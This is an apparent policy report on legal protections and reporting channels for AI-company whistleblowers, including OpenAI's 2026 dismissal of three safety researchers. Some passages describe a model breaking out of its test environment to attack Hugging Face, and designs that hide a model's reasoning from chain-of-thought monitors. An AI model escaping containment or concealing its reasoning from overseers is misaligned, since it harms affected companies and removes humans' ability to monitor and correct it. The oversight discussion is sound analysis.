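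SB 53 may not protect the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026. They worked on teams concerned with safety and with making models follow human intentions, so at least some of them were probably covered employees. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, Mikita Balesni wrote that the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI says all three broke its rules on sensitive information. On either account, the dispute concerns conversations with people outside the company, and SB 53 does not protect a report to an outside evaluator. The researchers might have a case if they had also raised a qualifying danger internally and could show that this contributed to their dismissal, but none is publicly known to have brought one.

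*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) treats the dismissals as proof that self-policing is dangerous. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so is not a neutral observer. The episode does at least show that a new whistleblower statute can leave out the people safety researchers talk to most.

### Senator Grassley's federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May with three Democrats and two fellow Republicans. The bill would cover far more people than SB 53. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of any business whose activity affects commerce, regardless of the business's computing power or revenue and whether or not the worker has a safety job.

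The bill protects reports of two kinds of problem. One is an "AI security vulnerability", a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art system. The other is an "AI violation", either a breach of federal law related to AI or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Security lapses and failures to respond to danger don't have to be illegal to qualify. Workers therefore would not have to prove that anyone broke a law, as Luskin points out in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*.

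Under this bill, neither Lena's job title nor the number of people at risk would matter, but she would still have to say what the danger was and why skipping the test was a poor response to it. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this is manageable, because federal whistleblower law has used the "substantial and specific" standard for decades and courts have not required a catastrophe. They are right that the harm need not be catastrophic, but her claim could still fail if it is not specific enough.

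The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how the two laws differ. Suppose an OpenAI employee had seen beforehand that a model might break out of its test environment and attack another company. Under California's law, the employee's protection would depend on whether the attack could cause more than $1 billion in damage or seriously hurt more than 50 people, and an intrusion into one company's systems might not qualify. Under the federal bill, it would depend only on whether the danger to the public or national security was substantial and specific, and whether OpenAI had failed to respond properly.

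The bill would protect workers who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with power to act. It would not protect workers who go to the press or to an evaluator, and neither does SB 53.

Under the bill, a worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, normally within 90 days, following the procedure for airline whistleblowers. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, she could take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) highlights the bill's six-year time limit, but that limit applies to the court case, and a shorter limit of three years applies once she knows the important facts. An employee who relied on the six-year figure could miss the deadline for the initial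 complaint and lose her claim.

Under the bill, a worker who won her case would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. For someone on a $300,000 salary who was out of work for a year, the doubled pay would be $600,000 before interest. It is unclear from the bill whether lost pay includes shares that would have vested during that year, which at an AI company could be worth more than the salary. Unlike the SEC's programme, the bill offers no reward for reporting.

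Employees could not waive these rights by contract, including by agreeing to arbitrate before using the complaint procedure. An exit agreement like OpenAI's in 2024 therefore could not take away a former employee's right to warn a regulator, though it could still forbid her to criticise the company in public.

### Costs and leaked secrets

SB 53 requires rich companies to run a reporting process and post a notice, which they can easily afford. The federal bill would apply to far more employers, since it defines AI to include any system that can learn from data. For example, a hospital that dismissed a nurse after she complained about its diagnostic software might have to defend a claim. A ban on retaliation costs an honest employer nothing until somebody sues, but defending even a weak claim is expensive for a small firm. Congress could reduce this cost by exempting small employers, but the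 bill would then leave out staff at start-ups.

Companies also worry that whistleblowers will expose trade secrets. California protects only reports made to officials or people inside the company, and its attorney general must "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets and national security before passing a report to other parts of government. The federal bill has fewer safeguards, because a worker could go to any member of Congress and the bill does not require that member to keep the report confidential. In 2024 Grassley's office gave the Washington Post the letter written by OpenAI's anonymous whistleblowers. That letter concerned contracts, but a company could reasonably worry that a letter describing how to misuse a model might also reach the press.

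The bill may also protect workers who reveal trade secrets less than its supporters hope. It covers only a "lawful act" of disclosure, and the existing federal immunity for revealing trade secrets applies only to reports of suspected lawbreaking. If Lena gave a regulator a document containing trade secrets about a danger that broke no law, the lab could argue that the disclosure was unlawful and therefore unprotected. Congress could solve this by extending the immunity to every type of report the bill covers.

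### Where the federal bill stands

Grassley's bill was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500. As of May 2026, its last recorded action was its referral to the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee on the day it was introduced (BillTrack50, 2025). Grassley welcomed a letter from 22 groups urging that committee's chair to back the bill (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*).

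Grassley has tried two ways around the committee. In June 2026 he and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment added contractors, but the original bill already included them. In late September Grassley sought unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes senators of both parties blocking one another's bills this way before the election recess.

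The defence bill was still under negotiation at the start of December, so the amendment could still become law. Otherwise, Grassley's bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November, so Grassley will lose his committee chairmanship, but several of his co-sponsors will be in the majority.

At the end of October, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats had urged Sam Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers. Altman has no legal duty to agree, and members of Congress can only ask until they pass a law.

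### What insiders contributed

OpenAI's former staff clearly influenced the federal bill. When Senator Grassley introduced it, his office mentioned his 2024 letter to Altman about OpenAI's restrictive agreements. He knew about the agreements because insiders had leaked the documents and complained to the SEC.

William Saunders, one of the "Right to Warn" signatories, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 17 September 2024, alongside the former OpenAI director Helen Toner. He told senators that for long periods OpenAI had security weaknesses that would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He also asked for better protection for whistleblowers. The bill that followed eight months later protects workers who report almost exactly the problem he described, and Josh Hawley, the senior Republican at the hearing, was an original sponsor.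 The testimony plausibly helped, though senators had other reasons to worry about foreign theft of American AI.

Insiders played a less direct part in California's law. AI company staff had publicly supported SB 1047, which also contained whistleblower protections, but Newsom vetoed it. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) names three advocacy organisations as the sources of the successful bill: Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project. Staff had helped put whistleblowing on the agenda, but they did not get the broad coverage that the "Right to Warn" letter had called for.

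### Europe's AI Act and its reporting tool

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied the Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the act. Reports must still concern illegal conduct, but the AI Act creates many more duties that a company can breach. Companies that put the most powerful general-purpose models on the European market must evaluate them and reduce their "systemic risks", which can include loss of control. The act presumes that a model is this powerful if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

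In Paris, Lena had relied mainly on France's broader whistleblower law. She can now also argue that skipping the test broke the AI Act. The lab might reply that the act is written mainly for models on the market and that only its own staff were using this one. She would not have to win that argument to be protected, because the directive requires only that she had reasonable grounds to believe her report was true.

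The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a model's developer can use it to send encrypted reports in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. For about the first eight months, the EU's whistleblower directive did not yet protect people who reported breaches of the AI Act. Some could rely on other areas of EU law, such as product safety, but the rest could rely only on anonymity.

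An engineer in San Francisco can send the AI Office useful information about a model sold in Europe. But if her American employer finds out and fires her, she will probably have to rely on American law.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places safety duties on frontier developers but has no whistleblower section. Staff in New York depend instead on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects them better than SB 53 in some ways. It covers former employees and many independent contractors, and its standard for public danger has no threshold of 50 casualties. Once the RAISE Act takes effect, staff can also report breaches of it under the general law. Illinois has also passed a frontier safety law, and staff there can already use the state's general whistleblower statute, which has a similar standard for public danger.

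### Federal bills that would override state law

Several proposals in Congress would replace state AI safety laws with a national one. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that it would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and undergo outside audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports that the draft would also protect whistleblowers and impose a three-year ban on state laws governing how companies develop models.

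The draft was later split into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft's safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, and that Trahan's office expected federal rules to replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. In September, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that senators were separately discussing a bill that would stop states from enforcing laws on certain AI risks. President Trump suggested at the time that he would not sign new rules for AI.

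An override of this kind would probably leave California's section 1102.5 in place, because it applies to every industry. SB 53's staff provisions are more vulnerable because they apply only to frontier developers and only to reports about AI. California could argue that they regulate employment rather than model development, since they are in the state's labour code. SB 53 itself does not apply where federal law overrides it.

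Staff could lose much of their protection even if California won that argument. If Congress cancelled a company's state-law duty to follow its own safety framework, breaking the framework would no longer violate California law. Section 1102.5 protects reports of lawbreaking, so Lena the product engineer would again have no violation to report, even if the federal law never mentioned whistleblowers. A federal duty to follow the framework would solve this for her, because section 1102.5 also covers breaches of federal law.

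Anthropic privately circulated a draft bill that, according to Wiblin, who opposes it, would have barred states from requiring companies to publish safety plans, report incidents or get independent evaluations. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite the language on state law.

By late November Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws less strict than the federal one (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Her version would be safer for staff, but "less strict" is hard to apply to whistleblower rules. If Congress paired it with protections like Grassley's, the federal rules would cover more workers and more kinds of danger, but California's would still be stricter in requiring an anonymous process with monthly updates. Unless Congress specified that staff keep whichever protection is stronger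 on each point, a court would have to decide whether to compare the two laws as a whole or provision by provision.

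## Reporting channels inside and outside the companies

California now requires the largest AI companies to have an anonymous reporting process, but few of them publish the details that determine whether staff can trust it.

### What an adequate channel does

Dana, the hypothetical engineer whose company cut its biological-weapons tests from six weeks to two, would need a channel that does five things:

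1. It protects her identity in a way she can check for herself.
2. It reaches someone who understands the tests and has the power to extend them.
3. It keeps her report away from the control of the people she is complaining about.
4. It gives her an answer by a fixed date, so that she knows whether the company is still looking into the matter.
5. It leaves a record, so that the company cannot later deny the warning and she can prove when she gave it.

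These aims can conflict. The person with the most power over a launch is often the executive who wants it to happen, and the colleagues who know the tests best may have helped shorten them. A record that proves Dana made the report could also expose her. One solution is a case number that only she holds, which she can reveal later if the company retaliates.

### Why anonymity is hard to check

OpenAI runs an "Integrity Line" that takes anonymous reports by voice or in writing. In its January 2026 policy, OpenAI states that it has "no way to access the metadata to determine your identity". That may well be true, but employees would have to take OpenAI's word for it, so the line is not verifiably anonymous. An outside provider appears to host the line, while OpenAI's Compliance team manages it. OpenAI does not explain in the policy what the provider records or could hand over.

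In the October 2024 version, OpenAI also prohibited staff from trying to find out who had made an anonymous report. The main text of the 2026 version omits this rule. A technical barrier is better than a rule if it works, but it does not stop a manager from guessing who made a report.

An independent audit of a company's reporting system could give staff assurance they can't get for themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June, gave all nine companies a zero for third-party certification of their reporting systems. A zero can simply mean that the institute found no information, but an audit would not reassure staff who had never heard of it.

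Even perfect technology can't hide Dana if her team is small. Suppose seven people knew about the shortened tests. One ordered the change, two approved it, and one has been on leave for a month. That leaves three people who could have written the report, and if Dana argued against the change in a meeting, her manager will be able to guess it was her without any metadata.

Dana could leave out the details that point to her, but OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a report that is "too vague". If the channel lets investigators send her questions while she stays anonymous, she can start with an outline and decide which ones to answer. The company can also review several recent tests at once so that the investigation does not point to one team.

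### What the companies' policies cover

OpenAI has published its full policy, and Anthropic has published part of its own. Outsiders know about the other three American companies' policies mostly from their codes of conduct and their answers to the Future of Life Institute.

| Company | What staff can report | Who receives reports | Is the policy public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern that its AI could cause harm | Managers, HR, Legal, Compliance or the Integrity Line | Yes |
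| Anthropic | Suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy; an internal policy covers breaches of law and other company rules | Several channels, including one run by an outside provider | Only the policy on scaling breaches |
| Google DeepMind | Breaches of Google's code of conduct; Google's survey answers also include AI safety | Several parties named in the code | Only the code |
| Meta | Breaches of its code of conduct; a process for catastrophic AI risk was in development in mid-2026 | For AI risk, an internal governance function, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk | Only the code and a harassment policy |
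| xAI | Imminent threats to public safety, among other matters | Government agencies; the internal recipients are not public | No |

xAI gave the Future of Life Institute (2025) a brief reason for keeping its policy private: "Only applies to xAI employees". OpenAI's policy also applies only to people who work for OpenAI, and publishing it has done the company no obvious harm.

The second principle of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes an anonymous process that takes concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. None of these companies is known to offer such a process. Meta's planned process also has a problem with independence, because the chief AI officer would receive every report about catastrophic risk, including reports about his own decisions.

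OpenAI's definition of its personnel leaves out former employees, whom the letter included. An appendix does protect them where EU law requires it. When the Future of Life Institute asked whom the policy protected from retaliation, OpenAI selected contractors, suppliers and academic partners but not former employees.

### Two procedures at OpenAI

OpenAI handles reports of misconduct differently from concerns about AI safety. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, assigns an investigator, and normally gives an update within 30 days.

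When an employee raises a safety concern, the Compliance team consults experts to check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The company says this is not a formal investigation and sets no deadline for it. It promises only to tell the employee when the review is over.

If Dana worked at OpenAI, Compliance could therefore find that the managers who shortened her tests had the authority and the facts they needed, and close the case without deciding whether two weeks was enough. Her complaint would be stronger if she could show that they intentionally broke a company safety policy, which counts as misconduct. California's law might also entitle her to monthly updates, whichever procedure OpenAI used.

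The current procedure is still an improvement on the 2024 one. Under that policy, OpenAI referred concerns about launches and other business decisions to the teams responsible for them, so a complaint about a rushed launch could go to the team in charge of it. People who gave their names when reporting a concern might receive feedback "on a case-by-case basis".

### Criticism in public

The letter's third principle would let staff take concerns to the public as long as they protected trade secrets. OpenAI's policy encourages internal disagreement but lists "media leaks" of confidential information as an example of misconduct. An employee who told a reporter about a skipped test, without revealing how the model worked, would be following the third principle but probably breaking OpenAI's rules.

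Google appears more permissive. The Future of Life Institute gave it 10 out of 10 for protecting responsible disclosure to the media when other channels fail, compared with 5 for OpenAI and 0 for Anthropic, Meta and xAI. But Google's score relies on its own survey answers, and companies may overstate their protections. In the same survey, OpenAI claimed "full" protection for disclosures to outsiders, a category that included journalists, but its accompanying note mentioned only government agencies. Outsiders could spot the difference because OpenAI's policy is public, but they can't check Google's answers in the same way.

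The institute called Meta's scores for policy quality "reasonable" but said that the company undermined them by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook who wrote a memoir about her time there. Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach.

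### The campaign to publish the policies

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) began its "Publish Your Policies" campaign on 30 July 2025, according to WIN (2025), an international network of whistleblower organisations that supports it. AIWI asks companies to publish first their reporting policies and then evidence that the policies work. *Call on AI companies*, a post arguing for the campaign, points out that these documents contain procedures and legal guarantees rather than trade secrets, and that publishing them takes little work.

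The Information reported that an unnamed AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter during the campaign. According to Transformer, AIWI had been asking the company's employees whether they supported better internal channels.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since published more, and OpenAI's new policy is 13 pages long, up from three. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new text at least partly addressed eight of the group's 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical.

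AIWI can claim only some of the credit for OpenAI's new policy. OpenAI told the group that it was already revising the policy when it received the recommendations. California's law also took effect 11 days before the date on the new policy, which refers to the law by name. The campaign probably influenced the policy's content more than OpenAI's decision to revise it. Google, Meta and xAI faced the same campaign but had not published full policies by June 2026.

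### How good the ratings are

The Future of Life Institute scores each company's reporting system on 29 features in five groups, drawing on international standards and the EU's whistleblower directive. The average scores out of 10 were 5.7 for Anthropic, 5.6 for Google, 5.4 for OpenAI, 4.7 for Meta and 1.0 for xAI.

The gaps between the top three scores are too small to mean much. OpenAI scored zero for letting investigators communicate with anonymous reporters, even though its published policy describes this feature. A full score on that item would raise its average to about 5.6, level with Google's.

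The institute and AIWI also disagree about complaints against executives. The institute gave OpenAI full marks for having a separate channel for them, but AIWI found no commitment to a separate process when misconduct involves senior leaders. AIWI's reading fits the published text better. OpenAI promises to check for conflicts of interest before assigning a case and says it may notify the board's audit committee, but it does not describe a separate channel for complaints about senior leaders such as the chief executive.

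The ratings are more useful for finding weaknesses that all the companies share. None scored anything for monitoring whether reporters suffer retaliation in the year after an investigation. Only Google scored any points for letting reporters appeal the outcome, and it got 5. If Dana's company decided that two weeks was enough, she would probably have nobody else there to ask.

### Help from outside the company

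Psst is a nonprofit that gives legal, strategic and media advice to technology workers who are thinking of raising a concern. In 2025 it had five employees and a network of outside lawyers, according to Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*. The lawyers work for free or on contingency, taking a share of any money the worker wins. Contingency is less useful to a worker who has not suffered retaliation and wants to report a danger that breaks no law, because there may be no money to win. Current and former workers anywhere in the world can apply, according to AIWI's *Psst.org*, but Psst decides case by case who qualifies for financial help.

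In January 2025 Psst opened an encrypted deposit box called the Safe. According to TIME, a worker can leave information there and ask Psst's lawyers to act only if someone else reports a similar concern. If both people agree, Psst puts them in touch. Two workers are harder to dismiss as disgruntled than one, and each can confirm what the other saw.

The weakness of this method is that a second person may never make a deposit. Suppose ten people know about a problem and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of making a deposit. The chance that at least one does is 65 per cent, but the chance that at least two do is only 26 per cent. A worker who thinks the danger is urgent should probably speak to a lawyer at once, which the Safe also allows.

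Karl Koch and Maximilian Nebl founded AIWI in 2024, and Whistleblower-Netzwerk, a long-established German nonprofit, hosts it. AIWI refers insiders to specialist lawyers and offers grants towards insiders' legal defence. Its service Third Opinion lets an insider question independent experts anonymously, without revealing confidential information. The insider and AIWI choose the experts together.

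Dana could use it to ask how long a company should spend testing whether a model can help with biological weapons. Her case would be much stronger if an expert said two weeks was far too short. But the answer may depend on what the model can do and what the company has already tested, and she could not disclose either.

Workers can contact journalists anonymously through SecureDrop, a system run by the Freedom of the Press Foundation. Semafor also mentions The Signals Network, which provides whistleblowers with legal support, housing and mental health care. Workers can reach regulators through the European AI Office's encrypted tool or the California attorney general's whistleblower hotline. In the United States, a report to a regulator is much more likely to have legal protection than a report to a journalist, even if the journalist is very good at protecting sources.

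None of these organisations can order a company to delay a launch, and the nonprofits can't inspect its records. They also depend on a small circle of specialists. Psst's co-founder Jennifer Gibson, for example, helped review AIWI's assessment of OpenAI's 2024 policy. Agreement between the groups is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though this overlap doesn't make the assessment wrong.

### Whether staff should report internally first

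OpenAI makes the companies' case in its policy, arguing that safety concerns are often best discussed in the ordinary course of work because resolving them is a "high context endeavor". This is a good argument, since Dana's colleagues know what the earlier tests found and why someone chose two weeks, while a regulator might need a month to learn the same things. Those colleagues may also be able to extend the tests before the launch. Keeping the report inside the company limits how many people learn about a dangerous capability. Transformer reports another argument, that internal channels can stop small problems from growing into crises.

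These advantages depend on the company acting on the reports it receives, and there is almost no evidence about how often AI companies do. Every company in the Future of Life Institute's index scored zero for measuring and reporting how well its whistleblowing system works. No frontier AI company is known to publish how many safety reports it receives, how long it takes to answer them or how many lead to a change. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish annual whistleblowing statistics, so companies can release such figures without exposing anyone.

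Individual cases are unreliable evidence of how well internal reporting works. If a company fixes a problem after an internal report, the public rarely hears of it, but an employee whose report fails may resign, sue or go to a newspaper. Public cases therefore make internal reporting look worse than it is, although they also miss the employees who were ignored and said nothing more.

Whistleblower advisers are wary of internal channels, at least for serious matters. AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer first and cites a warning from the National Whistleblower Center that company lawyers must act in the company's interest. OpenAI has partly addressed this by having Compliance, rather than Legal, coordinate reports, but AIWI says it is unclear how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and the executives.

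The blog Astral Codex Ten objects that if an employee complains internally and the same concern later appears outside the company, her employer will probably guess who was responsible. Yet reporting internally first can strengthen her legal position. In Britain, for instance, it is one of the conditions that can protect a later disclosure to a newspaper.

Dana should probably just tell her manager about an ordinary problem that her manager would want to fix. If she suspects senior executives, or thinks she may eventually have to go outside the company, she has strong reason to see a lawyer before her first report.

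AIWI has designed a survey that could show whether staff trust their companies' reporting channels. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. To keep out impostors, AIWI controls access to the survey, asks questions that only an employee of these companies could easily answer, and looks for suspicious patterns in how people complete it. People with a grievance may be more likely to take part, and the monitoring may put off the most cautious employees. No sample size or results are public.

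## Dismissals over confidential information

Raising safety concerns often involves handling confidential information, particularly when employees consult outside experts. If the company then dismisses an employee for mishandling that information, outsiders can find it hard to tell whether the real reason was the mishandling or the concern. The most prominent such dispute is over OpenAI's dismissal of Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni around 1 October 2026, and the public evidence does not settle it.

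### Retaliation and pretext

Retaliation is any harm an employer does to a worker for raising a concern, including dismissal, demotion and loss of equity. It is unlawful only if the law protects raising that concern. A pretext is a stated reason that hides the real one.

The reason a company gives for firing someone can be true and still be a pretext. Suppose Dana, the engineer who complained about shortened biological-weapons tests, emails the test plan to an outside biologist, and her company fires her, citing the email. She did break the company's confidentiality rules, but if the law protected her complaint, a court would ask whether the company would have fired her had she never complained. Nobody can observe that directly, so courts and agencies rely on circumstantial evidence.

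A dismissal three weeks after a complaint looks more suspicious than one a year later. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the US Supreme Court thought a 20-month gap suggested no connection at all. It also held that an employer's going ahead with a plan made before the complaint is not evidence of retaliation.

If Dana's company had let staff send test plans to outsiders for years, it would have to explain why it suddenly objected. Her best evidence would be two colleagues who had never complained and who received only a reminder after sending similar documents. Her case would also be stronger if the company gave one reason when it fired her and another in court.

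The burden of proof often decides a close case. Under *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), Dana would first have to show some link between her complaint and her dismissal. The company would then only have to offer a lawful reason. Dana would have to persuade the court that this reason was a pretext, and she would lose if the evidence were evenly balanced.

California's general whistleblower law is more favorable to workers. The state's supreme court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) that once a worker shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the burden of proof shifts to the employer, as it does under SB 53. The US Supreme Court held in *Murray v. UBS* (2024) that whistleblowers under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate.

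Under either approach, courts generally ask whether the company honestly believed the worker had leaked something. An innocent worker can therefore lose if the company investigated sincerely but reached the wrong conclusion.

### What happened at OpenAI

Current reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. A model that reasoned more internally might be more capable but would be harder to monitor. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account of the argument about such designs that preceded the dismissals.

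In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid these designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal.

OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to let METR, the outside evaluator, conduct a limited inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for it. METR contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs, so he was working on an inquiry OpenAI had approved while advocating a policy that OpenAI's staff were debating.

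On 1 September The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear.

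About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

Neither side appears to dispute this sequence. The sides disagree about whether the three gave an outsider anything confidential, whether they had permission for their outside contacts, and why OpenAI dismissed them.

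### OpenAI's account

In its first statement, quoted by Common Dreams, OpenAI said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Wall Street Journal's sources said the information had gone to an outside safety organisation. KJZZ reported that OpenAI later told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an evaluator.

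On 9 October OpenAI's research leaders said the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their letter. According to The Indian Express, they wrote that the company had never fired anyone for raising concerns and would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* adds that the company claimed to have found a "pattern of misconduct".

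OpenAI has not said publicly what the sensitive information was. When TechCrunch asked which policies the three had broken, the company did not answer directly, according to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*.

### The researchers' account

Each of the three describes a different conversation. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He had messaged Greenblatt on Signal as well as on OpenAI's Slack.

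Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. According to his account in the Journal, he was authorised to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it. Their joint letter also says he took care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

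Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had been given access for recruiting work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake, reported it at once and told nobody what it contained. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company did not object to the access itself.

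On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied being the source of The Information's story and said they did not believe they had exceeded their mandate in dealing with outsiders. Engadget quotes their claim that this contact took place "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite".

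Even if the denial about The Information is true, one of them could still have told Greenblatt something confidential. But all three have separately denied giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt says he never shares such information with reporters.

The letter asked OpenAI to embed outside auditors, keep its models monitorable, preserve open discussion and set clear rules on how staff may work with external safety organisations. OpenAI said it "strongly agreed" with the recommendations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi points out that the company would have said this whether or not it meant it.

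### How strong the case for pretext is

The three would first need to have made a report that the law protects, and their messages to METR or Greenblatt probably don't qualify. Balesni's discussions of the proposal with a board member and a senior executive are more likely to qualify, provided that what he raised meets California's tests.

The timing supports both sides. Korbak wrote that he had been raising concerns for months, and Balesni was circulating his proposal in August. At least some of this activity fell within the 90 days before the dismissals, which would trigger California's presumption of retaliation if the law protected that activity. But the press report came between the activity and the dismissals, and it gave OpenAI an independent reason to investigate.

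OpenAI was also worried about security more generally. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years* cites a source who said an executive moved a quarter of one division's engineers to security work in August. On 13 October, the Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding an audio recorder in an executive meeting room. That case has no known connection to the researchers, but it suggests the company's fears were reasonable.

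The researchers say that OpenAI had treated their conduct as normal until September. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security precaution in Silicon Valley. OpenAI says Signal was not an approved channel, though its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. If managers knew that staff used Signal and didn't object, the sudden objection would look suspicious. Disappearing messages prevent an employer from checking what an employee shared, but using them doesn't show that the employee shared a secret.

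OpenAI had also tolerated a good deal of public dissent. While still employed there, Balesni posted that AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans, and Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad he could say so. According to the researchers' own letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier". Speaking out alone was probably not enough to get someone fired.

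The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated comparable staff. The company says many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. A court would want to know whether any of them used Signal and what happened to the other people the security team questioned, but neither is public.

A pretext is plausible, but the public evidence falls well short of showing one. The weakest part of OpenAI's case is that, by the researchers' account, it gave them no written explanation. Privacy and the risk of a lawsuit may explain why a company says little in public, but they are poor reasons for not telling the people it dismissed what they had done. Balesni has said that part of him wishes it was "just a badly executed investigation". If it was, OpenAI may have treated the three unfairly without retaliating against them.

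### Congress and later events

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said on 1 October that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers" and promised to demand answers. In a letter dated 29 October, he and 19 other House Democrats posed 11 sets of questions. According to Constantin, they asked what the three had shared and with whom, why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They also cited a report that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack.

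The lawmakers wanted answers from OpenAI by 13 November, but no reply is publicly known. They could not compel one while in the minority. From January, a Democratic House committee could issue a subpoena.

None of the three is publicly known to have filed a legal claim by early December, though a claim in private arbitration might never become public. They still have time to sue, because California generally allows three years for a whistleblower lawsuit.

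### Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024, The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* relayed a report that the company had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling future AI systems, and his colleague Pavel Izmailov. According to Silicon UK, the dismissals followed an internal investigation, and it was unclear at the time what the two had allegedly leaked.

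In an interview that June, Aschenbrenner said he had shared a brainstorming document about safety and security with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing anything sensitive, and that this was normal practice at OpenAI. He said that when he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028.

He believed he was really fired over a memo in which he warned that OpenAI's defences against foreign spies were inadequate. He had received a formal warning for sending it to board members, and he said OpenAI told him explicitly that the memo was why it was firing him instead of warning him again. OpenAI later said his security concerns had not led to his departure.

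If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, the case that his dismissal was retaliation is much stronger than in 2026, because OpenAI gave his complaint as a reason for firing him. He would still have needed a law that protected the memo. Senator Grassley's federal bill would cover a warning like his.

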